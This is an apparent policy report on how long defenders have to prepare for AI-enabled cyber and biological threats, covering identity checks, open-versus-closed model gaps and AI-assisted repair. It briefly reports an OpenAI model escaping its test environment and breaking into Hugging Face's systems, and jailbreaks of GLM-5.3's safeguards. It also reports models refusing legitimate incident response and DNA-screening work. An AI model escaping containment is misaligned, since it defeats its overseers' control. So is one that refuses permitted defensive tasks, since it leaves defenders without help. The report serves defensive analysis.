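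The EU has the most ambitious plan. Its regulation came into force on 20 May 2024, according to the European Commission's *New round of EU Digital Identity Wallet implementing regulations adopted*. Member states have 24 months to offer a digital identity wallet, counted from the first detailed rules, which *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, from Estonia's information-system authority (RIA), dates to 24 December 2024.

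| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | The regulation comes into force |
| December 2024 | The first detailed rules start the 24-month clock |
| 24 December 2026 | Deadline for every member state to offer a wallet |
| First half of 2027 | Launch now expected |
| December 2027 | Banks, telecoms companies and the largest online platforms expected to have to accept wallets |

Almost every EU country will miss this month's deadline. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 would miss it. On 2 December, a senior Latvian official said that practically no country would be on time, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). An unofficial tracker, *eIDAS 2.0*, listed four countries as "live" in June, but it may be counting national apps that still lack certification under the EU rules.

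The slowest step so far has been defining what makes a digital identity wallet secure. The EU's cybersecurity agency wrote in a draft that nobody had deployed or certified a wallet in early 2026 and that the specification was unfinished, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* (2026). The Commission was still working on certification requirements in December, and Latvia was still preparing its own regulations and procurement. A government can't fix this delay just by deciding to hurry, as a company that has put off requiring passkeys could, because it can't certify an app until the requirements exist.

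Launching the wallets won't complete the defence either. RIA says that using one will be voluntary, so banks will need another way to identify remote customers after December 2027, and attackers will target whichever method is weakest.

### NIST's guidelines and people without documents

The United States has no national identity card and no federal equivalent of the EU wallet. Some states issue digital driving licences that people carry on their phones, each on its own timetable. NIST's digital identity guidelines are the main national standard for checking identity online. NIST (2025) finished the latest revision in July 2025, after almost four years, two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments. The previous major revision came out in 2017, when convincing deepfakes were barely possible.

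NIST's *Let's Get Digital* lists the main changes in its new identity guidelines, including controls against injection attacks and forged media, and support for backed-up passkeys and user-held wallets. Federal policy normally gives agencies a year to update existing systems to meet new NIST guidelines, so the deadline for these was summer 2026. The guidelines don't bind private banks, which have no such deadline.

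The revision also requires identity services to have a procedure for people who can't pass the standard check, for example because they have no passport or smartphone. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines Rev 4 Slides* describe two roles that can help. A trusted referee is a trained staff member who can decide unusual cases, and an applicant reference is someone who vouches for the applicant. Without them, a stricter check would shut out honest applicants. But services need time to train referees, and a deepfake might also fool a referee on a video call.

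### Signed records of a file's origin

A camera or editing program can give a file a signed record of which device or software made it and what changed afterwards. Anyone can then check whether somebody has altered the file since. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded C2PA, the group behind the main standard, in 2021. Google's Pixel 10 phones have attached such records to photographs since 2025. A California law requires large online platforms to show users these records from January 2027, and makers of new cameras and phones to offer them from 2028.

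Origin records could help a bank that receives photographs of documents, but they are the least useful of these replacements for checking identity. A camera will sign a photograph of a screen showing a deepfake, because the photograph itself is real. Most genuine photographs still have no record, so a missing record doesn't show that a photograph is fake. Records will become more common only as people replace their phones and websites stop stripping the records from uploaded files.

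### Weeks for some checks, years for others

The times in the middle column are rough estimates for an organisation that has decided to act.

| Change | Time for one organisation | What wider protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Call-back rule for payments | Weeks | Staff following it, and correct numbers on file |
| Ending voice recognition | Weeks | Another check for people who bank by telephone |
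| Requiring passkeys | Months | Customers enrolling, and safe recovery of accounts |
| Accepting identity wallets | Months, once wallets exist | Certification, national launches and voluntary uptake |
| Checking origin records | Months | New phones and cameras, and websites that keep the records |

Only part of this defence therefore takes years to put in place. A company could adopt a rule this month that would prevent it from losing $224,000 to a fake executive next month. A bank that opens accounts by selfie can buy a better detector, or have applicants hold a passport against the phone so that an app can read the signed data on the passport's chip. The chip makes a forged document much harder to use, but the bank still has to check that the passport belongs to the person holding the phone. Until digital identity wallets are common, the bank will usually have to do this by checking the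 person's face.

### How long chip cards and caller ID took

American banks and shops spent most of the 2010s replacing magnetic-stripe cards with chip cards, which are harder to copy. Visa announced its plan in August 2011. From October 2015, four years later, the loss from a counterfeit card used in a shop fell on the bank or the shop, whichever had not upgraded. By 2019 Visa was reporting that about 80% of American shops accepted chip cards, and that counterfeit fraud in upgraded shops had fallen by 87%. Petrol stations, which had to replace the card readers in their pumps, had until April 2021, nearly ten years after the announcement.

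Criminals moved to payments where the chip made no difference. The Federal Reserve estimated that fraud on in-person card payments fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote payments, mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud went up. Online shopping was growing anyway, so some of the increase in remote fraud would have happened without chips. Still, a bank that replaces its voice check should expect more attacks on its account-recovery line, and it would be better to fix both together.

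Caller-ID authentication left large gaps even though the law required it. It was meant to stop criminals from making almost any number appear on a victim's phone. In the American system, the caller's phone company signs a statement about whether the caller is entitled to use the number, and the receiving company checks it. Engineers began work on the standard in 2013, Congress required it in December 2019, and large phone companies had until 30 June 2021 to put it into operation. Smaller companies had one or two more years.

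The requirement covered only the parts of the network that run on internet technology, because older lines can't carry the signature. A call that crosses one of those lines loses its signature, even when both ends have upgraded. TransNexus, a telecoms software company, found in 2024 that only about two in five of the calls it measured still had a signature when they arrived. The Federal Communications Commission did not propose rules for the older lines until April 2025, almost four years after the main deadline. A bank therefore can't treat an unsigned call as a fake. Calling back avoids most of this problem, because the employee chooses the number.

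If European wallets spread as fast as American chip cards did, they would reach 80% coverage about eight years after the regulation, in 2032. They could spread faster, because an app doesn't need a new card reader in every shop, or slower, because Europeans will have to choose to install a wallet, whereas American banks posted chip cards to their customers.

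## How soon after a capability first appears can attackers use it?

Anyone can now buy a convincing voice clone online, so banks no longer get advance notice of that threat. Hacking ability has spread more slowly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could build complete software attacks by itself, but at first only partners Anthropic had chosen could use it. A water company with an unrepaired pump controller was therefore no easier to attack the day after the announcement than the day before. The vulnerability window opens on the arrival date, when attackers can first use the capability, rather than when it is first demonstrated.

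Some attackers can use a new capability sooner than others. An intelligence agency might steal a model within weeks, while a criminal gang has to wait until somebody publishes one that is about as good. The easiest date for outsiders to observe is the release of an open-weight model. Its weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone can download them, run the model and modify it. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can refuse requests and ban users.

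### Toner's case for using the delay

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, proposed making the most of adaptation buffers as an alternative to nonproliferation, which here means keeping dangerous AI away from most people indefinitely. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had argued for nonproliferation in a paper that called for tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees with them that AI could make terrible attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society cannot reliably stop them today. They disagree about whether anyone can restrict access for long.

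Toner expects indefinite controls on AI to become more intrusive and less effective because, as Bernardi and colleagues also argue, any given level of capability keeps getting cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming laptop a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon keeps falling. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner would rather use temporary controls to buy time for hardening.

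Defenders can get more time in two ways. Developers can keep new models private for longer, which delays attackers' access to new capabilities. Researchers can also forecast a capability before any model fully has it, so that work on defences starts sooner. Some developers already run trials that measure how much their models would help people make biological weapons, and Toner counts these trials as a source of forecasts.

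The main weakness, which Toner concedes, is that the buffer may be much shorter than the time needed to put the defence in place. Its length depends on competition between AI developers, which is unrelated to how long a utility keeps its controllers. The buffer could also disappear suddenly if somebody found a way to make already downloaded models much better at hacking. Toner is not optimistic about a world in which several such threats arrive within a few years.

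Ee and Kraprayoon point out that the delay keeps useful products off the market, makes a developer's claims hard to check, and creates a divide between organisations with access and those without. They add that people may mistake the delay for safety, and give the example of China's zero-Covid policy, which kept infections down for about two years while many elderly people remained unvaccinated, and then ended in a wave of deaths.

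Using a few months' delay to strengthen defences seems better than relying on a ban, though someone who expects a weapon that could kill millions may still find the delay inadequate. Even partly finished defences usually protect some people, whereas a ban that eventually fails leaves no protection behind. DNA screening is an exception because it does little good until most sellers take part.

### How far open models trail closed ones

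To measure the delay, evaluators give open and closed models the same tests. They find the first closed model that did about as well as a given open one and count the months between the two releases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published its first figures of this kind in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

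The lower end of the range comes from 70 short tasks, which vary from some a data analyst might manage to some that need ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The upper end comes from simulated company networks. One requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI has few such networks and treats this result as weaker evidence. The networks also have no security staff defending them, so the results are of little use for judging attacks on a well-defended company.

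The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, but GLM-5.2's general ability was closer to that of a model from December 2025. By that measure, it was two months further behind in general ability than in hacking.

| Who measured it | Open model (weights released) | Closed model it roughly matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
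| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6–7 months, counted from October |
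| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |

The figure from the research institute Epoch AI, given by Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, counts back from October. Counting from 28 August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, gives a gap of about five months, well within AISI's range. The later date may explain why Epoch's figure seems to show that the gap had stopped shrinking or had even grown. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

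*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The gap grew only because 29 days had passed without a better open model, so the arrival date should be based on the gap at release. Raschka's figures cover general ability, though, and CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show that the gap in hacking ability can differ from the general gap by a couple of months.

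The gap also depends on the kind of hacking. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports Z.ai's own results, in which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of finding software flaws, compared with 83.8 for Claude Fable 5, a model less than three months older. GLM-5.3 was behind at turning flaws into working attacks. Defenders who schedule repairs using a single estimate of the gap for all kinds of hacking could therefore have months less than they expect before attackers start finding the flaws.

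A capability is often cheaper to use by the time it appears in an open model. AISI estimated that a full run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. Running a model privately takes more equipment. Cornelißen puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 GB, which is too much for an ordinary laptop but within reach of a well-funded gang.

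All of these comparisons start from a closed model's release date. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The delay since the first demonstration could therefore be longer, but defenders can't use the extra time if nobody tells them the capability exists.

### What makes the buffer shorter

Once a developer releases a model's weights, almost anyone can use its capabilities, including attackers, and the developer can't reverse the release. Z.ai knew that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at hacking, partly because it had trained the model to find flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. It acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the model once the weights were out.

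The safeguards were weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on the protected Claude models they tested. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and whose policy of restricted access Z.ai had criticised, so they had a reason to stress the contrast. But AISI, which sells no models, had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models.

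Theft could end the buffer sooner for the thief. Somebody who copied a closed model's weights would have the full capability at once, perhaps unnoticed. A slower method is distillation, training a new model on the answers of a better one, which Ee and Kraprayoon call profoundly difficult to stop. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models to build Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models on cyber tasks. The Decoder thinks that result fits the accusation. A model may learn little about hacking when it is distilled from one that refuses to discuss it, but the result doesn't prove that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models.

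Other developers may reach the same ability themselves. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, did almost as well as Mythos Preview in a British government test of complete attacks. Restricting one model therefore delays attackers only if the developers of similar models are careful too. Knowledge of individual flaws is even harder to restrict. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos.

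Sometimes attackers get a new capability at the same time as everyone else, because they use the same public service. In autumn 2025 Anthropic caught Chinese state-linked attackers using Claude, its ordinary commercial model. A company can at least spot such misuse and close the accounts, but nobody can switch off a model that runs on the attacker's own machines.

### What makes it longer

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could use its capabilities before attackers did. Fortune (2026) reported in April that access began with large technology companies whose software many other services depend on. If those companies repaired their products before similar models spread, the repairs would protect millions of customers who had never used the model. The restriction only had to delay attackers long enough for people to finish the repairs.

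OpenAI is somewhat less strict and gives vetted security staff different levels of access to its specialised models. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the strongest of these models, which it released in November under the same arrangement.

Governments can also impose a delay. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the public release of OpenAI's newest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Such a ban also keeps the model from defenders, so the buffer can run out without them repairing anything.

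Refusals delay attackers who depend on closed models, but they can also obstruct defenders. When the AI company Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its systems in the summer, the leading American models refused to help, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai makes a similar argument against restricted access, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. Those developers do have much of the repair work to do, and many could not have used Mythos Preview in April. But publishing the weights also gave attackers the same tools.

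Moonshot tried another method with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web reported in October that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%. If that predecessor was Kimi K3, from July, and scores had risen steadily in between, the lost 9.5 points would equal about 16 days of progress. The last points on a test are usually the hardest to gain, so the real delay may be longer. But anyone who downloads the model can train it on the kind of material Moonshot left out.

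### Amodei's estimate of the time left

On 5 May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that other leading developers were one to three months behind and Chinese ones "maybe six to 12 months" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*). He said the world had roughly that long to repair the flaws that Mythos was finding. If that guess is right, Chinese models should catch up between October 2026 and April 2027, counting from the April announcement.

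They came close sooner than Amodei guessed. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after the announcement and less than four months after he spoke. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the result a little more cautiously. His guess about other leading developers was also too long, since GPT-5.5 had nearly caught up before Amodei made it.

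Epoch's index supports the six-month estimate better. It gives GLM-5.3 a score of 160 and Mythos Preview 165. The best closed models gained only six points over the following six months, so a difference of five is not trivial. By that measure, no open model had fully caught up by late October, and the estimate could still turn out to be right. But an attacker doesn't need a model as good as Mythos Preview, only one good enough to exploit a flaw that somebody hasn't repaired. For a hospital or a utility, it is safer to assume that the buffer lasted a little under five months.

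That was enough time for Mozilla but not for most open-source maintainers. Eleven days after GLM-5.3's release, they had fixed only about 18% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

AISI warned in July that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would soon repeat the unusually large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Six weeks later, GLM-5.3 mostly repeated that jump. This is only one case, but it is some evidence against the hope that open developers will take much longer to copy the most dangerous jumps than to copy ordinary progress.

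### Attacks that used AI

Attackers were using AI well before GLM-5.3 came out. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber defence, describes a campaign in autumn 2025 as the first large-scale cyber espionage carried out almost entirely by AI. Anthropic said at the time that the campaign targeted about 30 organisations and that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers used a model far weaker than Mythos Preview.

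In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, found previously unknown flaws and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face later used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in. No criminal was involved, so the incident is not evidence of how quickly attackers take up new models. It shows that a closed model could carry out a complete intrusion against a real company before any open model of similar strength was available.

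By mid-August attackers had done this deliberately. Researchers at the security company Dream found that they had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Booz Allen, apparently describing the same campaign, says it hit several government organisations and the suspected attackers were Chinese. An agent is the software that steers a model through a long task, and the model can be open or closed. Whichever kind these attackers used, they acted without GLM-5.3's weights, which Z.ai released about two weeks later.

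The clearest change in the autumn was the rise in the number of flaws coming to light. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) writes that so many critical flaws became public in late October that people called the month "Black October". Lambert has long argued for open models, but describes this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. However, a flaw can be published without being used in an attack, and some of the strain on security teams came from having to repair so many at once.

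In the same weeks, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by hijacking one of its own AI tools. The other steps needed no AI, according to the security executive Ori Segal, quoted in *The Jerusalem Post* in November. Lambert warns against reading much into the theft, because cryptocurrency companies were losing money to hackers long before it.

These cases are a poor measure of when a capability arrived, because victims may take months to notice an attack and often can't tell which model the attacker used. But they suggest that capable groups start using AI as soon as it is useful, so it would be unwise to assume a long gap between when attackers can use a capability and when they do.

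### Why biological capabilities may arrive later

A model that can write a software attack can often carry it out too, because the whole job takes place on computers. If a model explains how to grow a virus, somebody still needs a laboratory, the right materials and enough practical skill to notice when an experiment has gone wrong and repeat it. A person without those things may not be able to use the capability until well after they can download the model. A trained virologist may be able to use it the same day, or the model may add little to what they already know.

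AI is making laboratory skill less scarce. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperformed experts with doctorates at writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments. These results come from question-and-answer tests, and a beginner may not be able to describe a failed experiment well enough to get a useful answer. Still, troubleshooting is the help that beginners need most.

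A biological attack requires materials as well as skill. If DNA screening fails to stop a buyer from getting those materials, much of the extra delay in biology depends on skill alone.

Nobody has measured how long that extra delay is. AISI says its cyber figures can't support conclusions about other fields. Toner judged that models able to help beginners make known pathogens were close enough for preparation to start. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that biological risks "may soon follow" those in cybersecurity.

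Defenders will need whatever extra time they get. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that a few weeks' head start may have been enough for some software companies, but that vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and screening take far longer to prepare. If a closed model showed a dangerous biological capability this month and open models trailed it by four to seven months, as in cyber, anyone could download a model with that capability from some point between April and July 2027. The American screening policy will not be in full force until October.

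## Does the gap close if AI speeds up defenders too?

Suppose a defence takes 24 months, and 18 of those months are spent on steps that AI can't shorten, such as waiting for plant shutdowns. Attackers need 12 months to get the matching capability, and AI can speed up all of that work. If both sides start today and AI speeds up neither, the vulnerability window is 12 months.

Now suppose both sides have the same AI, and it makes their work five times as fast wherever it can help. Attackers are ready in 2.4 months. Defenders finish six months of work in 1.2 months but still spend 18 months on the fixed steps, so they need 19.2 months. The window grows from 12 months to 16.8 because AI saves attackers 9.6 months and defenders only 4.8.

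### Fixed and compressible time

For either side,

*Time needed = fixed time + compressible time ÷ speed-up*

where compressible time is how long the work that AI can speed up would take without it. Subtracting the attackers' time from the defenders' gives the window:

*Window = (defenders' fixed time − attackers' fixed time) + (defenders' compressible time − attackers' compressible time) ÷ speed-up*

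As the speed-up grows, the second part shrinks towards zero, eventually leaving only the difference in fixed time. Equal speed-ups therefore shorten the window if the defence has more compressible time than the attack, and lengthen it if the defence has less.

The table compares the defence above with another that also takes 24 months but has only three fixed months. All figures are in months.

| Speed-up | Attackers ready | Defence with 18 fixed months | Window | Defence with 3 fixed months | Window |
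|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 24 | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| 2 times | 6 | 21 | 15 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 times | 2.4 | 19.2 | 16.8 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| 10 times | 1.2 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 5.1 | 3.9 |

The formula explains why the water companies' window stayed at a year when 12 of their 36 months were fixed. They and the attackers each had 24 months that could be shortened, so an equal speed-up of any size would leave the window unchanged.

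Attackers can also face steps that AI doesn't speed up, especially in biology. If laboratory work took six of the attackers' 12 months no matter what AI they had, the window in the first example would stay at 12 months, however large the speed-up.

Giving defenders better AI than attackers has a limited effect, because AI doesn't shorten the fixed steps. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Even if AI did all the defenders' compressible work instantly, while attackers got only the fivefold speed-up, the window would be 15.6 months. With a fivefold speed-up on both sides, defenders could get back to a 12-month window by cutting 4.8 months from the fixed steps (for example, by approving a budget sooner) or by starting 4.8 months earlier.

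### AI-written repairs

Most of the evidence on how much AI helps these defences is about software. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) reviewed what AI systems had done with real programs up to early November. By October 2025, AI agents could find, confirm and fix flaws without human intervention, although people still checked the results. Google's agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by then.

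Maintainers accept most AI-written fixes, at least in the programmes that publish figures. They merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet, a programme run by the security company Trail of Bits, and every fix submitted by PortGPT, an agent that adapts existing Linux fixes to older versions. The Defense Factory, OpenAI's repair service for partner organisations, has a rollback rate of 0.53%, or about one fix in 190.

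Defenders who can't get the best closed models don't lose much when fixing software flaws. On a test of real, publicly catalogued flaws, the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%, compared with 81% to 84% for two of OpenAI's models.

A low rollback rate doesn't show that the fixes work. People usually undo a fix because it broke something, and they may never notice one that leaves the flaw in place. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of people patching flaws with AI help, cites an earlier finding that 31% of the AI patches that passed a popular programming test did so because its checks were weak. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a patch that passes its tests can still fail to remove the flaw.

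Human programmers also failed to remove the flaw completely in about 7% of 4,080 security fixes, according to an older study cited by Lbath and colleagues. It is hard to say whether AI does better, because researchers have measured repair less than any other part of this work.

Faster patch-writing has not yet shortened the usual wait for a fix. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws and passes them to vendors, has recorded a median wait of 96 to 119 days every year since 2016. Google's Chrome team is an exception. In 2026 it fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days, or 16 to 26 days when the report credited an AI system.

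A good patch helps little if nobody sends it or has time to review it. By November, maintainers had merged 69% of Patch the Planet's patches but fixed only 24% of the 2,118 flaws it had reported. If each patch fixed one flaw and the 69% counts every patch sent, at most about a third of the reports came with a patch.

Checking a finding before reporting it seems to help. Maintainers had fixed 25% of the Anthropic reports that an outside firm had reviewed, and 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly. The two groups of reports may differ in age and importance, so the review may not explain the whole difference. Developers were also slow to fix large batches of reported bugs before AI. From 2019 to 2023, an older automated tool reported bugs to Linux developers, who fixed 26% of them within 90 days.

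Writing and installing a fix takes two months in total, of which writing takes two weeks. Even an AI that wrote perfect fixes instantly would therefore cut the total by only about a quarter. In demonstrations, AI has turned public fixes into working attacks within hours, so Lbath and colleagues suggest that installation may now be the critical delay.

The best-measured way to speed up installation is silent automatic updating, which doesn't use AI. In research covering 8.4 million vulnerable computers, silent updates reached half the machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates. They are useful for browsers and office computers, but not for a controller that has to keep running.

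The attackers' side of the formula hasn't visibly sped up yet either. Among flaws the US government lists as exploited, the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing has been two to five days every year since 2022. Lbath and colleagues think attackers may not yet be using AI at scale, or may be using it in ways the records miss. So the fivefold speed-up is an assumption about what could happen, and the 2026 records don't show it on either side.

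### Rewriting old code

AI could also help to remove a whole class of flaws at once. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Older languages such as C allow these errors, and newer ones such as Rust prevent most of them. Memory errors fell from 76% of the flaws in Google's Android system in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, as its developers moved to safer languages.

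The strongest evidence for this approach comes from new code, whereas power stations and hospitals mostly run old code. In the published examples that Lbath and colleagues found, the C programs that AI had translated into safe Rust were at most a few thousand lines long. Those examples date from 2024 and 2025, so current models can probably handle more, but nobody has yet shown that AI can translate the large programs that industry depends on.

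Removing code may be easier than translating it, and flaws in the removed code need no patch. Anthropic used an AI model to help remove a fifth of the code that a stranger can reach before logging in to OpenSSH, a widely used program for controlling computers remotely.

When AI rewrites the software in industrial equipment, it mostly saves programming time. The owner still has to test the new program and wait for a shutdown to install it, and a rewrite probably needs more testing than a small fix. Mathematical proofs might eventually replace some of that testing. Anthropic has used AI to prove that 239 entry points in 123 software libraries can't crash, but the proofs cover only inputs of limited size.

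### Cheaper checks on DNA buyers

AI has made one step in DNA screening, verifying the customer, much cheaper. In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) tested five AI models and two human experts on 41 profiles based on real researchers, each paired with an invented order for a dangerous sequence. The screener had to confirm the customer's employer, check that it was a genuine life-science organisation and that the email address belonged to it, search sanctions lists, and look for earlier work that would explain the order.

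The experts took almost 16 minutes per customer, at a cost of $14.04. With the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the check took two and a half minutes and cost $1.18, including a person's time to read the AI's report and decide what to do. That time accounts for about $1.08 of the cost, so cheaper AI can save at most another ten cents as long as a person makes the decision.

Gemini was right about whether to raise a concern 90.2% of the time, and the experts were right 89.0% of the time. With only 41 profiles, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 10 to 14 percentage points or more, so the AI might still be noticeably better or worse than the experts. The person who marked the answers also knew which came from AI, and one of the researchers builds screening software that DNA sellers use.

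Customers who lie are a harder problem. All 41 profiles described people whose careers anyone could look up. In a small extra test with a fabricated customer, every AI set-up caught most of the warning signs, but eight out of ten still accepted part of the deception. Acelas and colleagues therefore want people to keep the final decision.

They also had to leave out several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, which often refused the task on biosecurity grounds.

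The $1.18 doesn't cover asking the customer for more information and checking the reply. Another estimate that Acelas and colleagues cite puts customer checks at £73 per flagged order, perhaps because it includes more of this follow-up. AI saves about £10 per check at recent exchange rates. If the higher estimate is right, that saving wouldn't change many sellers' minds.

The saving matters more on the lower estimate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, according to IFP, so the manual check would cost 7% to 20% of the order price and the AI-assisted one less than 2%. IFP expects cheaper checks to persuade more sellers to screen, but not enough to make a law unnecessary.

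If faster customer checks make a screening law easier to pass, most sellers may start screening sooner. But saving 13 minutes per customer doesn't speed up NIST's tests or the time it takes to write the rules.

The slow parts of replacing identity checks are similar. AI could write much of the code that a bank needs to accept passkeys, but customers still have to enrol. It might help officials to draft the missing security requirements for the EU wallet, though member states would still have to agree on them.

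### When AI finds more flaws than people can repair

Faster AI can also add to the defenders' work. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models an organisation that uses AI to find flaws in its own systems. Some of the findings are actionable, meaning that they are real and need a repair. These join a backlog, which staff can clear only at a limited rate. The backlog grows whenever

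*actionable findings per month > repairs possible per month*

Suppose a company gets 10 actionable findings a month and can repair 15. AI can increase the findings by half before a backlog forms. If AI doubles them to 20, the backlog grows by five a month.

This need not last, because the company eventually runs out of old flaws and can then find new ones only as fast as they appear, for example through new code or careless changes to settings. If it can repair flaws faster than that, it will eventually clear the backlog, but otherwise the backlog will keep growing.

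For a single flaw, Faghani calculates exposure as

*Exposure = repair time − time to build a working attack*

with a minimum of zero. Both times start when somebody discovers the flaw. If the repair takes 60 days and the attack takes 45, the exposure is 15 days. If AI makes the attackers five times as fast, they need only nine days and the exposure rises to 51. Saving ten days on the repair reduces it to 41.

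This gets worse when there are more findings than staff can assess. Serious flaws then wait behind minor ones, and each unrepaired flaw counts for more in the model.

Faghani then simulates attacks spreading between 260 connected systems, a few of which are hubs with many connections. In the simulation, AI has made discovery eight times as fast. One defence doubles the rate of repair, and the other separates the systems by making the connections an attack can spread through 60% weaker.

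| | Faster repair | Separation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk (compromised share of systems, weighted by importance) | 0.657 | 0.828 | 0.623 |
| Extent of spread | 0.587 | 0.790 | 0.548 |
| Average backlog per system | 0.330 | 0.883 | 0.343 |

In networks with hubs, Faghani's results show lower risk with faster repair (0.657) than with separation (0.828), and the difference is much larger than the margins of error. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which says that separation can reduce the spread of attacks more than faster repair does in such networks. Separation should do best at limiting the extent of spread, but it reduced that only slightly from 0.838, the level with neither defence.

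The discussion section repeats the claim, which may be left over from an earlier version of the paper, since Faghani reran this comparison after changing the model. Either way, the paper is not reliable evidence that separation works better than repair.

It isn't good evidence for the opposite either. The ranking depends on comparing a doubling of the repair rate with a 60% cut in connections, and the two could have very different costs. A utility whose controller will never get another update can't double its repair rate however much it spends, so cutting connections may be its only option.

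The simulated attackers are also extremely successful. Under all three defences, they compromised a fifth of the systems, weighted by importance, within about two and a half of the simulation's 70 time steps. Faghani calls the simulation synthetic, and its settings don't come from a real organisation.

### When attackers attract more attackers

Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model attackers' behaviour in more detail. In their main model, each attacker working on a flaw attracts others, then exploits the flaw and leaves. Attacker growth is the rate at which each attacker attracts others minus the rate at which each leaves. Defenders must discover the flaw and then patch it, and patching may have to wait until they have dealt with the flaws they found earlier.

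The number of attackers on an unpatched flaw can grow exponentially. At the same time, the chance that the flaw is still unpatched falls roughly exponentially. How fast it falls depends on whichever is slower, discovery or spare patching capacity, which is the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws appear. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if

*attacker growth < discovery rate* and *attacker growth < spare patching capacity*

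If either condition fails, the expected number is infinite. Most flaws would still have a finite number of exploits, but the few that stayed open for a very long time would attract so many attackers that the average would be infinite. The real number of attackers is limited, so "infinite" is better read as "very large".

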